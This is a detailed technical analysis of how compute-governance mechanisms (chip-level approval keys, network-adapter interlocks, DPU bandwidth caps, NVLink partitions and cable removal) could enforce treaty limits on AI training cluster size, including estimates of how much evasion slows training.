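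The approval service needs to keep track of all active approvals, but it doesn't need to find the cable. An accelerator that belonged to two approved clusters could decrypt data from one and pass it to the other, so the service would have to count clusters connected in this way as one.

Petrie and Aarne also describe a version of step 3 without an approval service, in which each guarantee processor looks up public keys in a local table. If the table has a key for every accelerator in the world, the data is private but the cluster can be any size. If it has keys for only 16 accelerators and the operator can't change the table, the result is essentially Fixed Set.

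In an international agreement, control over the approval service would be sensitive, because whoever ran it could prevent another country's data centers from forming new clusters. FlexHEG could give control over the rules to the chip's owner, a group of states or some other combination of parties. For the version with local tables, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring manufacturing publish its own table, so that others can check that the tables match.

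### What the accelerator can control

A limit in the chip applies wherever the chip goes. If a smuggler moves an accelerator to an undeclared data center, the accelerator still needs approved keys to join a cluster. FlexHEG could also require regular firmware updates, for example every three months, and block any chip that didn't install them. An owner then couldn't keep a chip offline indefinitely to avoid a new rule.

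The limit also covers the scale-up network, whose traffic never reaches the adapters or Ethernet switches. It could therefore divide a 72-accelerator rack into nine groups of eight.

If the traffic is encrypted, the verifier also doesn't have to trust the cables or ordinary switches. An operator could add a hidden cable or replace a switch, but that wouldn't give an unapproved accelerator the key it needs.

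This protection must cover every route out of the chip. If it covered only NVLink, an operator could send data over PCIe to the server's main processor and from there to other accelerators. Petrie and Aarne put the H100's PCIe bandwidth at 128 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for NVLink. The detour would slow training, but PCIe is far faster than the 1 GB/s that BIS suggested for a whole pod. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delays to PCIe to make the detour less useful.

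Blocking PCIe completely would make the accelerator useless, because it needs to receive users' requests and return answers. Most of the machines sending those requests have no guarantee processor, so the accelerator needs some connection to ordinary equipment, and that connection needs a bandwidth cap.

Individual chips can't easily enforce a cap on a whole pod, because each measures only its own traffic. Each chip could get a fixed share of the pod's allowance, but an idle chip's share would go unused. Without fixed shares, the chips would have to coordinate. The approved set in the BIS example includes network cards, so those cards could enforce the cap at the pod's boundary instead.

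### A few compromised chips

An operator might not have to defeat the limit in every accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between pods that are supposed to be separate.

If one compromised accelerator in each pod had access to a 400 Gbit/s network connection, it could send DeepSeek-R1's 1.34 TB of gradients in 27 seconds. Eight such accelerators per pod could do it in less than four seconds, which is shorter than the 10-second training step. In a pod of 256, the operator would have to tamper with only about 3% of the chips. If each chip instead stopped working without a license, the operator would have to tamper with all of them.

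The encryption procedure has a related weakness. Each accelerator uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI systems often send the same data to many devices. An attacker who extracts the keys held by one recipient can read the traffic from every accelerator that sends to it and forge messages from those accelerators. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a digest of earlier messages with their private keys. This would help expose forgeries but would not stop the attacker from reading the traffic.

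### New chips and old ones

Encrypting the fastest links takes a lot of computation. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 operations per byte. At NVLink's 900 GB/s, that comes to 6.75 × 10^13 operations per second, or about 3% of an H100's peak 8-bit performance. They treat the 3% figure as a rough estimate of how much computing power, energy or board space encryption would use. Encrypting PCIe traffic would take about 0.5%.

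Designers would probably use dedicated circuits to encrypt traffic between accelerators. The H100 has such circuits for PCIe, but encrypting NVLink traffic would probably require more. Chipmakers have a commercial reason to add them, because the encryption protects customers' models from theft. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that NVIDIA had suggested NVLink encryption might be possible on its Blackwell accelerators. A cluster-size limit could use the same circuits, but would also need rules for distributing the keys. Authenticating only randomly chosen parts of the traffic would be less demanding, but O'Gara and colleagues expect it to be less secure than full encryption.

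Replacing older accelerators would take much longer than adding a circuit to one new product. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If designers had started in December 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate for on-chip mechanisms, with 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread deployment.

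These estimates may be too optimistic for a treaty that limits AI development. Petrie and Aarne assume that the total stock of computing power continues to grow quickly, which makes older chips a shrinking share of it. If a treaty reduced purchases of new accelerators, older ones would remain important for longer. A cluster of older accelerators could also exceed a fixed limit such as 16 H100-equivalents, even if they were no longer useful for training the most advanced models. Operators cannot add new silicon to accelerators already in use, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that they can fit limits to the networking equipment around them.

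Fixed Set also needs a secure way to replace failed chips without letting operators add extra ones. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

### Chip designers and switches

Every major chip designer would have to cooperate. Adding a guarantee processor to a chip requires access to the chip's proprietary design and separate work for each type of accelerator. Even a change to existing firmware usually needs the manufacturer's digital signature. If one designer refused, operators could build clusters of any size from its chips, since those chips would not check for approval. The US think tank CNAS (2024) therefore proposed a hardened security module for all high-performance data center AI chips.

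Some switches would need changes too. An ordinary switch can forward encrypted data without reading it, but some switches also do part of the computation, for example by adding up gradients as they pass through. NVIDIA calls its version of this technology SHARP. A switch has to decrypt the gradients before adding them, so Petrie and Aarne propose making these switches FlexHEG devices with their own keys for decrypting the incoming data and encrypting the result.

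The verifier would then have to trust those switches as well as the accelerators. An operator could avoid this by turning off computation in the switches, but training would be slower. If it stayed on, a compromised switch could be more useful to an evader than a compromised accelerator, because it would hold the session keys of every accelerator whose data it adds up.

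## How would a limit in the network adapter work?

A limit in the network adapter would control the data entering and leaving the server, without changing the accelerator. Commercial adapters already contain most of the necessary circuits, so operators could install such a limit much sooner than one that requires new accelerators. Control over the limit is the harder problem, because in the products closest to this design, the rules are set by the company running the data center, which is the company a verifier needs to check.

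### What an adapter does to each packet

When a server sends a gradient, the adapter copies the data out of memory and cuts it into packets. It adds a header to each packet with the sender's and recipient's addresses, and may also encrypt the contents. The receiving adapter checks each packet for errors, removes the header and writes the contents into its own server's memory. AI data centers often use packets of about 9,000 bytes, so the 16 GB update of an 8-billion-parameter model becomes about 1.8 million packets.

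In many AI clusters, the adapter reads the accelerator's memory directly, a technique called remote direct memory access (RDMA). The server's operating system helps set up the transfer but doesn't handle the packets. A speed limit in the operating system could therefore miss this traffic, while the adapter has to process all of it.

The adapter has very little time for each packet. A 400 Gbit/s link can carry 595 million packets per second of the smallest size Ethernet allows, according to *Network Traffic Hashing*, a set of benchmarks by the engineering company Amodo Design. That leaves 1.7 nanoseconds per packet. With 9,000-byte packets, the rate is about 5.5 million per second. Fast adapters therefore use dedicated circuits for routine work and leave setup and unusual cases to programmable processors. Those circuits can easily read an address, add the packet's length to a counter and compare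 the total with a limit.

### Rules that the server's software can't change

A driver on the server usually configures an ordinary adapter, so anyone who controls the server can change the adapter's settings. The bandwidth monitor that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested had a similar weakness because it ran on the operator's servers.

A DPU can keep its settings on the card. The NVIDIA BlueField-3 that Amodo Design used has 16 processor cores, 32 GB of memory and its own operating system. Having a separate operating system protects the card's rules only if the server cannot manage the card. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN Service v26_4* (2026), a deployment guide, describes a configuration that prevents this. The DPU looks like an ordinary adapter to the server, while administrators manage it through a separate "out-of-band" network. The DPU also acts as a barrier between the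 server and the data center's network.

AMD offers a more complete separation for its Salina DPU in a mode it calls "bump in the wire". The DPU sits on the network link and takes only electrical power from the server. It needs no driver on the server, and administrators manage it over the network.

Cloud companies wanted this separation for commercial reasons. They have to keep customers apart, protect the network and measure usage in every server, as AMD's *Architecture Matters* explains. A customer who rents a whole machine may control all its software, so the provider needs to enforce its rules outside that software.

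Petrie and Aarne cite Amazon's Nitro system as a precedent. Amazon moves security-sensitive work from the server to a Nitro card, which uses the network adapter as a hardware boundary between virtual machines (simulated computers that let several customers share a server). Petrie and Aarne say other companies do something similar but publish less about it.

Nitro is good evidence that an adapter can enforce rules against a server's users, but much weaker evidence that it can enforce them against the server's owner. Amazon controls both the server and the card, and under a treaty Amazon would be the operator. NVIDIA's configuration has the same limitation, because the data center's administrator sets the root password for the DPUs' management controllers. A verifier would need a DPU whose rules the operator could not change alone.

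### From a signed policy to a slower link

The FlexHEG proposal and existing DPUs suggest how an adapter could enforce a cluster-size limit:

1. The adapter checks the signature on its firmware when it starts. It also checks the version number, so that an operator can't reinstall an older version with weaker rules. It then signs an attestation of its identity and firmware for the verifier.
2. It loads a policy that lists the other members of its pod, the bandwidth cap for outside traffic and an expiry date. It accepts the policy only if the required parties have signed it.
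3. It checks the identities of the adapters on the list and exchanges encryption keys with them. Traffic between these adapters runs at full speed.
4. It sends all other permitted traffic through a rate limiter.
5. It counts the bytes it exchanges with each partner and sends the verifier signed totals.

Under FlexHEG, different changes could require different approvals. For example, an operator might be able to lower its own cap but need the verifier's signature to raise it or to add a member to the pod.

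The keys in step 3 matter because an operator can forge an address. Suppose servers A and B are in a pod and server C is not. If A's adapter checked only the address, the operator could label packets for B and reprogram a switch to deliver them to C. With encryption, C would receive the packets but couldn't read them. Petrie and Aarne report that modern adapters already have circuits that can encrypt up to 800 Gbit/s as the data passes through. The keys also let the adapters distinguish traffic within the pod from traffic leaving it, which is necessary for a low cap on each server.

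A common way to build the rate limiter in step 4 is a token bucket. The limiter keeps an allowance, measured in bytes, which grows at the capped rate *r* until it reaches a maximum *b*. Each packet uses up an amount equal to its length, and a packet larger than the remaining allowance has to wait. In any period of *t* seconds, the adapter can send at most:

*b* + *r* × *t*

With a cap of 1 MB/s and a maximum allowance *b* of 1 MB, a server could send at most 61 MB in a minute. The choice of *b* can matter as much as the cap. Lucid Computing proposes 1 Gbit/s for each pod, averaged over 60 seconds, or 7.5 GB per minute. If a designer set *b* to 7.5 GB, a pod that had been idle could send 15 GB in the next minute, twice the intended amount. A much smaller *b* would prevent this but might delay legitimate bursts, such as a batch of generated images.

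The limiter also needs a clock that the operator can't adjust. If the clock ran at twice its normal speed, the allowance would grow twice as fast and the cap would double. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping as a requirement for FlexHEG.

As with accelerators, a cap on a whole pod has to be divided among the adapters or enforced at a single exit. With a single exit, most adapters would communicate only with other members of the pod, and one gateway would carry all outside traffic and apply the cap. Lucid Computing's design, which is not yet built, puts a traffic shaper on the pod's outside link. The company suggests that two sides that don't trust each other's equipment could each install a device, with the two connected in series. The stricter limit would then apply, so an operator would gain nothing by weakening only its own device.

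### The adapter as an interlock

Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", a FlexHEG component on the accelerator's main data path that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the accelerator. If an operator disables the interlock without replacing it, the accelerator receives no work. A device that only watches the accelerator, by contrast, can fail without affecting the accelerator's work.

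An alternative to the network adapter is the management module in many servers, which controls the machine's basic functions and can measure its power use. Engineers could replace that module fairly easily with a FlexHEG version. But it isn't on the main data path, so an attacker could feed it false readings more easily than they could the adapter.

An interlock can also work without information about the accelerator's internal design. It controls the exchange of encryption keys, so it can identify the devices in the cluster. Engineers could therefore adapt it to a new accelerator with less help from the chip's designer.

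The interlock could be part of the accelerator chip, a small chip beside it, part of its memory or a separate device on the network. Placing it further from the processor makes its task easier because less data passes through it. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, an H100 exchanges about 3 TB/s with its memory, while a fast network adapter handles about 100 GB/s.

The network adapter may be a promising place for an interlock. It has its own processors and encryption circuits, and its simpler design gives attackers fewer openings than a server's main processor does. An operator can also replace it without replacing the accelerator. Amazon, for instance, uses its own adapters in its NVL72 systems, which are NVIDIA racks that hold 72 accelerators.

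Some existing adapters might need only new firmware, although their manufacturer would have to sign it. Petrie and Aarne think a third party might be able to modify an adapter without the accelerator designer's help. That could avoid much of the wait for new accelerators to replace older ones.

The speed comes with some loss of trust, because auditors would find it harder to check the firmware of a proprietary adapter than a small, open-source guarantee processor. Putting the FlexHEG functions in a separate part of the adapter would give auditors less to examine.

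An interlock also has to keep up with every increase in network speed, while a passive monitor can stay in use for longer. To make this easier, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the interlock read a buffer in the adapter and control its encryption circuits, leaving the rest of the packet processing to the adapter's usual hardware. An even simpler interlock that only read the buffer could count traffic, but without control of the encryption it couldn't determine who was able to read the traffic.

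### Cloud companies with their own adapters

The largest cloud companies have their own protocols for forming clusters and their own hardware for managing and encrypting traffic. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that replacing these with a FlexHEG version would be costly, though probably possible. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each design network adapters. A standard treaty adapter would have to work with each company's software and match the performance of its network, or the company would have to redesign both.

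A company could instead add the limit to its own adapter. This would disrupt its network less, but the verifier would have to trust hardware the operator designed. Auditors would also have to examine several designs instead of one, and re-examine each design when it changed.

Another option is to leave the company's adapter in place and add a second device outside it, similar to AMD's bump in the wire. The second device would not need to decrypt traffic, because a cap depends only on the amount of data. But it couldn't rely on packet addresses to decide which traffic to exempt, since an operator could forge them. It would therefore work best at the edge of a pod, where the cap applies to all traffic.

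The objection is therefore stronger against a universal replacement for network adapters than against adapter-level limits in general. But it suggests that smaller operators, which buy standard adapters, would be easier to equip than the companies with the largest clusters.

### Amodo Design's prototype

According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Amodo Design built a prototype in 2026 that uses DPUs to limit the bandwidth of each server tray. A tray is a unit that slides into a rack. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, for example, has 18 compute trays, each with two main processors and four accelerators (HyperAccel, *Know Your Enemy, Know Yourself, Part 4*).

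Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the prototype a success and treat it as support for bandwidth caps. Their account doesn't identify the hardware or give any measurements, and Amodo does not appear to have published any. The prototype therefore supports the basic idea but leaves open how closely the DPUs held to the cap over short periods, whether inference slowed down, and whether an administrator of the tray could have changed the limit.

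The company's published benchmarks come from a different project, which tested whether a DPU could record a digital fingerprint of all the traffic on a link. Amodo Design found that the BlueField-3's 16 cores could not keep up with 400 Gbit/s. The card's encryption hardware leveled off at about 162 Gbit/s, because each packet had to travel from its memory to the encryption circuits and back.

Those results don't rule out a bandwidth cap, which requires much less work per packet, but they suggest that full-speed traffic within a pod should stay in the adapter's dedicated circuits. The capped traffic, at 1 Gbit/s, is less than a hundredth of what the encryption hardware handled, so a DPU could inspect it more closely.

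### BlueField Astra

Commercial products are moving toward central control of all the adapters in a tray. At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA announced BlueField Astra, a system for the Vera Rubin NVL72. Cloud companies already used NVIDIA's DPUs to control north-south traffic between users and a cluster. Software on the server configured the separate, faster adapters that carried east-west traffic between accelerators.

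In Astra, these adapters are called ConnectX-9 SuperNICs, and each connects directly to a BlueField-4 DPU in the tray. The cloud company sends its policies to the DPU through an out-of-band port, and the DPU programs them into the SuperNICs. The SuperNICs apply the policies in hardware, so the data doesn't have to pass through the DPU's processors. The DPU also monitors the SuperNICs without relying on the server's main processor.

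NVIDIA designed Astra for "bare-metal" rentals, in which a customer's software runs directly on the machine. The customer can use the SuperNICs to move data but can't change their policies or see how the provider has set up the network. The DPU can control which accelerator nodes may communicate, and the provider gets a record of the policies and settings.

A cluster-size limit would need much of this, including partner lists, enforcement in hardware and monitoring from outside the server. With one DPU per tray, a rack would also have only 18 policy controllers. Dividing Lucid Computing's 1 Gbit/s cap equally among them would give each tray about 56 Mbit/s.

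But the cloud company controls Astra. It can loosen a policy as easily as tighten one, and NVIDIA's description includes no role for an outside verifier. An international agreement would need a version that cannot raise the cap without the verifier's signature but still lets the company run its ordinary network services. The agreement would also need a way to prevent the company from replacing the DPU's software with a version that skips the signature check.

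The out-of-band management port would need a limit too. NVIDIA lists the port's speed on the BlueField-3 as 1 Gbit/s, or 125 MB/s. An operator who could route data through it could send the 2 GB compressed update of a 72-billion-parameter model in 16 seconds. Blocking the server's access to the port isn't enough if the operator can run their own programs on the DPU.

### No other way out

A cap on an adapter limits training only if the accelerators have no faster route to the outside. Suppose every declared adapter in a pod enforces its cap, and together they allow 1 MB/s. An operator then adds one ordinary 400 Gbit/s adapter, which can carry 50,000 times as much as the others combined. The 16 GB update that would take 4.4 hours under the cap now leaves in about a third of a second, while the declared adapters still report that they are complying.

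Those reports would be accurate, because each adapter can attest only to its own traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say a complete monitor would have to cover every physical adapter and the management networks. Lucid Computing would also require inspectors to look inside the servers at least once, mainly for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones.

A limit in the adapter would have a gap even if nobody installed an undeclared card, because NVLink connects accelerators without going through the adapter. In a Vera Rubin NVL72, NVLink joins all 72 accelerators across the 18 trays, so a strict cap on every tray's adapters would still leave a cluster of 72, far above the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

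The interlock design blocks other routes by putting the accelerators in a secure enclosure, with the interlock as the only way in for data. If the interlock is a network adapter, the enclosure has to contain every accelerator that NVLink connects, along with the server's main processors and PCIe connections. That could be one server for older systems, but it would be most of a rack for an NVL72.

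Engineers could also pair accelerators with approved adapters, so that each accelerator exchanged data only through those adapters. An undeclared adapter would then be useless to the accelerator, even inside the same server. But the pairing would require new accelerator firmware, so the chip's designer would have to cooperate.

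## How would a limit in the switches work?

A switch can limit cluster size by running out of ports, blocking data between groups of accelerators, or slowing the links that lead out of a group. An operator can also remove the fast cables between switches. Products on sale today do much of this, even inside NVLink racks, where traffic never reaches a network adapter. However, the operator controls the settings, as with adapters.

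### Too few ports

Cisco's clusters show how ports restrict the size of a network. In its 256-accelerator cluster, each 64-port leaf switch uses 32 ports for servers and 32 for links to spine switches. The eight leaves' 256 links fill every port on the four spines. Cisco's 512-accelerator cluster needed 16 leaves and eight spines.

A treaty could therefore limit the number of switches or ports that an operator may have. But the same switches can connect more accelerators if the operator changes the wiring. Without spines, each leaf can use all 64 ports for servers, so eight leaves can connect 64 servers, or 512 accelerators. Data bound for a different leaf would first cross NVLink inside the server to reach the port connected to that leaf. Cisco plans to use a newer switch that can run 64 ports at 800 Gbit/s or 128 at 400 Gbit/s. With 128 ports each, eight of these switches could connect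 1,024 accelerators in the same way.

Smaller switches would leave fewer spare ports for connecting to other switches. A 16-port switch could serve two eight-accelerator servers and nothing else. But an operator could unplug one of a server's eight links and use the free port to reach another switch. Even one 400 Gbit/s link would be fast enough for training across the two groups. A port limit works only if inspectors, or the switch itself, can also check what each port connects to.

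### Dividing an NVLink rack

Adapters can't limit the NVLink traffic in an NVL72 rack, but that traffic passes through NVIDIA's NVSwitch chips, which can divide the rack into separate groups of GPUs. In the GB200 version, these chips together carry 130 TB/s, according to NVIDIA.

NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management*, a guide for administrators, shows how to split a rack into two groups of 36 accelerators. The administrator deletes the default partition, which contains all 72 accelerators, creates two empty ones, assigns each accelerator to one of them, and resets the accelerators. Accelerators in different partitions then cannot communicate over NVLink. Each accelerator can belong to only one partition at a time, so none can pass data between the two groups over NVLink.

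Partitions could be much smaller than 36 accelerators. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, lists the GB200's 16-bit speed as 2,500 trillion operations per second. At that speed, each accelerator is about 2.5 H100-equivalents and the whole rack is about 182. Six accelerators would fall below both the 16-H100-equivalent limit and the memory limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A treaty that used those limits but counted groups connected only by slow links as separate clusters could divide each rack into 12 partitions.

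NVIDIA built this feature to keep different customers apart, and according to the guide, it doesn't isolate other networks or storage. Each accelerator in the rack also has a 400 Gbit/s adapter, which could carry traffic between partitions at 50 GB/s in each direction, compared with 900 GB/s over NVLink. That is 18 times slower, but still 400 times faster than the 1 Gbit/s that Lucid Computing would allow an entire rack. A limit would therefore need both partitions in the NVLink switches and a cap on the other network.

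The settings are also easy to change. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* describes management software that lets even a cloud company's customers create partitions and move accelerators between them. The software compares the actual partitions with the requested ones and corrects any differences. By default it fully checks each rack every 10 minutes, which catches changes made directly on the switches. A verifier could use a similar process to enforce a list of approved partitions, but it would need control of the list and some assurance that the operator hadn't replaced the software.

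### Ethernet and InfiniBand

Switches between servers can also keep groups apart. In an InfiniBand network, a central program called the subnet manager sets the routes through the switches and assigns ports to partitions. Ethernet switches can divide one physical network into several virtual ones. Cisco used a common method for this, VXLAN, in its 512-accelerator cluster. VXLAN adds 50 bytes to each packet, but in a test that combined data from 64 accelerators, bandwidth was 389 GB/s with VXLAN and 390 GB/s without it.

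Complete separation would also block users' requests, so each group needs a slow connection to the outside. Many switches can limit the rate on a port, but the wiring determines whether the limit has any effect. In Cisco's cluster, a limit on the links from leaf switches to spine switches would not affect most of the traffic.

To use such a limit, an operator would have to give each pod its own switch. Seven eight-accelerator servers would fill 56 of the 64 ports and leave eight for uplinks, the links that lead out of the pod. Together, those eight ports could carry up to 3,200 Gbit/s, so the limit would have to apply to their combined traffic, or the operator would have to leave all but one empty.

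Slower standard ports alone might not be enough. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that ordinary Ethernet cables usually carry at least 1 Gbit/s, 1,000 times the cap they suggest. They propose special equipment with two settings, 1 Mbit/s and 400 Gbit/s, and a visible control that inspectors or cameras could check. The verifier would not need to see the operator's models, data or code.

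The limit could also differ by direction. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 85 KB/s for a pod serving Llama 3.1 405B is for incoming text. Outgoing answers need only 17 KB/s, because a model processes text faster than it generates it. A lower outgoing limit would slow the export of gradients without affecting users.

### Removing the cables between racks

Unplugging cables requires no new equipment, and inspectors can see the result, but the operator has to unplug the right cables. In the main network of Cisco's 256-accelerator cluster, half of the 512 fibers connect leaf switches to spine switches. If the operator removed only those, all 256 accelerators would still be connected through the leaf switches. Removing the other half, which connect the servers to the leaf switches, would split the cluster into 32 separate servers.

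Those servers could still communicate through the four 100 Gbit/s ports that each has for storage and outside access. Together, the four ports are as fast as one of the unplugged accelerator ports, so the operator would have to replace these links with slower ones too. At 1 Gbit/s per server, sending the 16 GB update of an 8-billion-parameter model would take 128 seconds, which would make conventional training very slow. But the compressed version, about 219 MB, would take less than two seconds, so limiting training that uses compressed updates would require a much lower cap on the remaining links.

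Newer racks would retain more computing power if every cable between racks were removed. A GB200 NVL72, for example, would still have 72 accelerators connected by NVLink. At 40% of its realistic peak 8-bit speed, it could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about 80 days. NVIDIA also allows two 36-accelerator racks to share NVLink cables and act as one unit, so inspectors would have to look for such pairs as well.

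An operator who unplugs cables to limit a cluster's size can plug them back in just as easily. Scher and Thiergart see this as both an advantage and a weakness. Governments could relax the limit if large training runs became safe, and might be more willing to join an agreement they could easily leave. But a country could abandon the limit after a change of government. Scher and Thiergart accept that unplugging cables would work, but doubt it is a good long-term solution.

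### How soon a limit could be ready

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that limits in networking equipment would take one to two years. They rated the feasibility of these limits as high, meaning they knew of no major technical obstacle. They estimated that Fixed Set limits in the accelerators would take three to five years, mainly because operators would have to replace their accelerators. They rated the feasibility of these limits as medium, meaning the idea needs some new technology that fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year.

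These estimates assume strong political support, comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks. If an effort with that support began in December 2026, networking limits would be ready between late 2027 and late 2028, and chip limits between late 2029 and late 2031. Scher and Thiergart call the estimates quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them.

Ansari, writing in April 2026, also considers limits in networking equipment closer to ready than limits in chips. He rates external limits on cluster size as "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. He rates chip-level limits as "speculative", the lowest of his four grades, which is for concepts with no clear route to a working product.

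Ansari is more pessimistic about chips partly because he based each rating on the most advanced publicly documented version and chose the more cautious view when sources disagreed. Scher and Thiergart instead estimated what a large emergency program could achieve. Neither assessment is strong evidence for a particular date, but both give the same order.

### Lucid Computing's design

Lucid Computing proposed a more complete design in 2026. It combines a bandwidth cap with limits on memory and on the routes data can take. It is meant to stop an operator from training models larger than today's largest while still allowing inference.

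The operator would divide the data center into pods just large enough to serve an approved model. Lucid's example is a GB200 NVL72 rack serving a model with 6 trillion parameters, which is Lucid's estimate of the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable. A traffic shaper at each rack's uplink would enforce the cap. Requests would reach the racks only through a router that assigns them at random, so the operator could not choose which rack received a particular request. Cameras, secure enclosures and spot inspections would protect the equipment and help detect hidden connections.

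The shaper would measure only the amount of data, so the verifier would not need access to model weights or users' unencrypted messages. That should make the design easier for companies to accept than network taps that record content for checking.

When Lucid published the design, nobody had built it or tested it against an attacker. The company planned to build a prototype at a partner's cluster. Lucid develops systems of this kind, so it has an interest in favorable results. Anthropic's Claude, an AI system, produced the appendix that derives the cap and the slowdowns, but the appendix gives its formulas and most of its inputs, so readers can check the main figures.

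### Where the 1 Gbit/s cap comes from

The cap has to leave enough bandwidth for a rack that is serving users at full capacity. Lucid's example model uses 400 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes about 800 billion operations. The appendix assumes that the rack performs 360 × 10^15 operations per second while reading users' requests:

360 × 10^15 / (800 × 10^9) = 450,000 tokens per second

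At four bytes per token, the text comes to 1.8 MB/s. Lucid triples this to 5 to 6 MB/s to cover encryption, formatting and repeated transmissions. Images use more data per token and could raise the total to 30 to 60 MB/s. Traffic in the other direction is lighter, at 1 to 2 MB/s for text and about 10 MB/s for embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text).

Lucid recommends a cap of 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over 60 seconds. This is about twice the highest estimate, so compliant operators shouldn't notice the cap. Text alone would need less than a twentieth of it.

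### The slowdown formula

The appendix then considers an operator who wants to train a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size of the approved one. It assumes that training takes 8 bytes of memory per parameter, or 480 TB in total. Each rack has 13.5 TB of accelerator memory, so one copy of the model would need 36 racks.

That rules out DiLoCo with one rack per group, so the operator would have to use pipeline parallelism across racks. Each rack passes about 32 KB of intermediate results, called activations, to the next rack for each token. During training, messages of the same size also travel backward through the model to compute the corrections.

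Lucid estimates the slowdown as:

slowdown = T × 2(S − 1) × A / (f × B)

T is the number of tokens per second that each rack would contribute without a cap, S is the number of stages in the pipeline, A is the size of each message, and B is the cap. The factor 2(S − 1) is the number of forward and backward messages for each token. The term f is the share of racks that can use a given message.

Suppose first that the operator can send every message to the right rack, so that f is 1. Lucid sets T at 12,000 tokens per second. With 36 stages, each token requires 70 messages:

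12,000 × 70 × 32,768 / 125,000,000 ≈ 220

The cap alone would therefore make training about 220 times slower.

Random routing increases the slowdown because most messages arrive at racks that hold the wrong stage. If the operator spreads the 36 stages evenly, only about one rack in 36 can use a given message, and the slowdown rises to about 7,800. If the operator also stored training data in the memory of the racks' main processors, each rack would have 30.5 TB, which would reduce the pipeline to 16 stages and the slowdown to about 1,500. Compressing the activations by a factor of four would reduce the slowdown further, to about 370.

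Several of the appendix's assumptions favor the operator. These include that no machines fail, that racks can compute and communicate at the same time without loss, and that fourfold compression is available, although nobody has shown that it works when training a model of this size from scratch.

### Correcting the rack's speed

Lucid's figure of 12,000 tokens per second makes the results look stronger than they should. It corresponds to 288 × 10^15 operations per second, or 40% of the 720 × 10^15 that NVIDIA lists as the rack's 8-bit speed. For the GB300, a related rack with the same listed speed, NVIDIA notes that such figures assume sparsity unless it states otherwise. Sparsity lets a chip skip zeros arranged in a certain pattern. Ordinary training doesn't produce that pattern, so it can't use this shortcut.

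SemiAnalysis lists 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second for each GB200 accelerator without sparsity, or 360 × 10^15 for the rack. Lucid's assumed training speed is 80% of that rack figure, because it takes 40% of a peak twice as high. Its appendix supports the 40% by citing Meta's Llama 3 405B, which reached 38% to 43% of peak speed in training. Applying 40% to the lower peak gives 6,000 tokens per second and halves every slowdown.

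| Situation | Stages | Lucid's slowdown | Corrected slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap alone | 36 | 220 | 110 |
| Random routing, accelerator memory only | 36 | 7,800 | 3,900 |
| Random routing, all fast memory | 16 | 1,500 | 750 |
| Same, with activations compressed fourfold | 16 | 370 | 185 |
| Same, but the operator controls the routing groups | 16 | 25 | 12 |

Lucid also considered an operator who achieved eightfold compression and trained an unusually narrow model, which has smaller activations. It calculated a slowdown of about 140 times and concluded that the design would always impose a slowdown of at least 100 times. The corrected figure is about 70 times.

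The correction doesn't change how long an evader's run would take under the cap, because bandwidth limits the run in all of these cases. It changes only the comparison with training without the cap, which would take twice as long as Lucid assumed. For a run of 10^27 operations with random routing and fourfold compression, an operator with 10,000 racks would still need about four years under the cap.

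A slower rack also handles fewer users. It could read about 225,000 tokens per second, and its heaviest mix of text and images would need 15 to 30 MB/s. Lucid could therefore halve the cap to 0.5 Gbit/s without reducing its safety margin, and the lower cap would restore the original slowdowns.

### Control of the routing groups

The last row of the table describes what Lucid considers the most important remaining risk. A large data center would have several routers, each assigning requests at random within its own group of at least 100 racks. If the operator could choose the groups, it could load the same stage of the model onto every rack in a group. Any rack in that group could then use a message sent to the group.

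Random routing would no longer slow the run, and compression would reduce Lucid's estimate to 25. At that rate, the same 10,000 racks could finish the 10^27-operation run in a little over three months instead of four years.

Lucid therefore recommends that auditors assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. After each reshuffle, an evader would have to move 14 to 30 TB of data into each rack to make the groups uniform again, which would take 30 to 70 hours at 125 MB/s. Lucid suggests that even weekly reshuffling would greatly hinder an evader, but 70 hours is about 40% of a week, and the evader could train for the rest. Daily reshuffling would be much stronger, since the evader could not finish moving the data before the next reshuffle.

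### Models closer to the current frontier

The slowdown is also smaller for smaller models. A model twice the size of the approved one, rather than ten times, would need 96 TB of memory, which would fill the fast memory of four racks. If the share of parameters used per token and the size of the activations stayed the same, Lucid's formula with the corrected speed gives a slowdown factor of about 37 with fourfold compression, which is still large but much lower than 185.

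For a model that fits in one rack, an operator could use a method like DiLoCo. At 8 bytes per parameter, a rack's accelerators could hold a model of up to about 1.7 trillion parameters during training. With the compression that Lidin and colleagues used, an update for such a model would be about 46 GB and take six minutes to send under the cap. Random routing would offer little protection, because every rack needs the same averaged update.

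Lucid excludes training within a single rack from its estimates, but claims that the cap and router would still prevent efficient training across racks. The calculation above casts doubt on that claim. If each rack trained for an hour between exchanges, a six-minute upload and a download of similar length would add only about 20% to the training time. It isn't yet clear whether such heavy compression works for models with more than a trillion parameters.

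At the lower cap of 1 Mbit/s that Scher and Thiergart suggest, sending the same update would take more than four days. But the rack could then receive only about 31,000 tokens of uncompressed text per second, a small fraction of what it could process.

### What operators would have to change

Lucid Computing expects the most burdensome requirement to be limiting pods to inference. Many AI agents search the web, run code or use other software. To do this under the design, the model would write a short instruction as part of its answer. A program outside the pod would carry out the instruction and send the result back as a new request, which the router would assign to another random pod.

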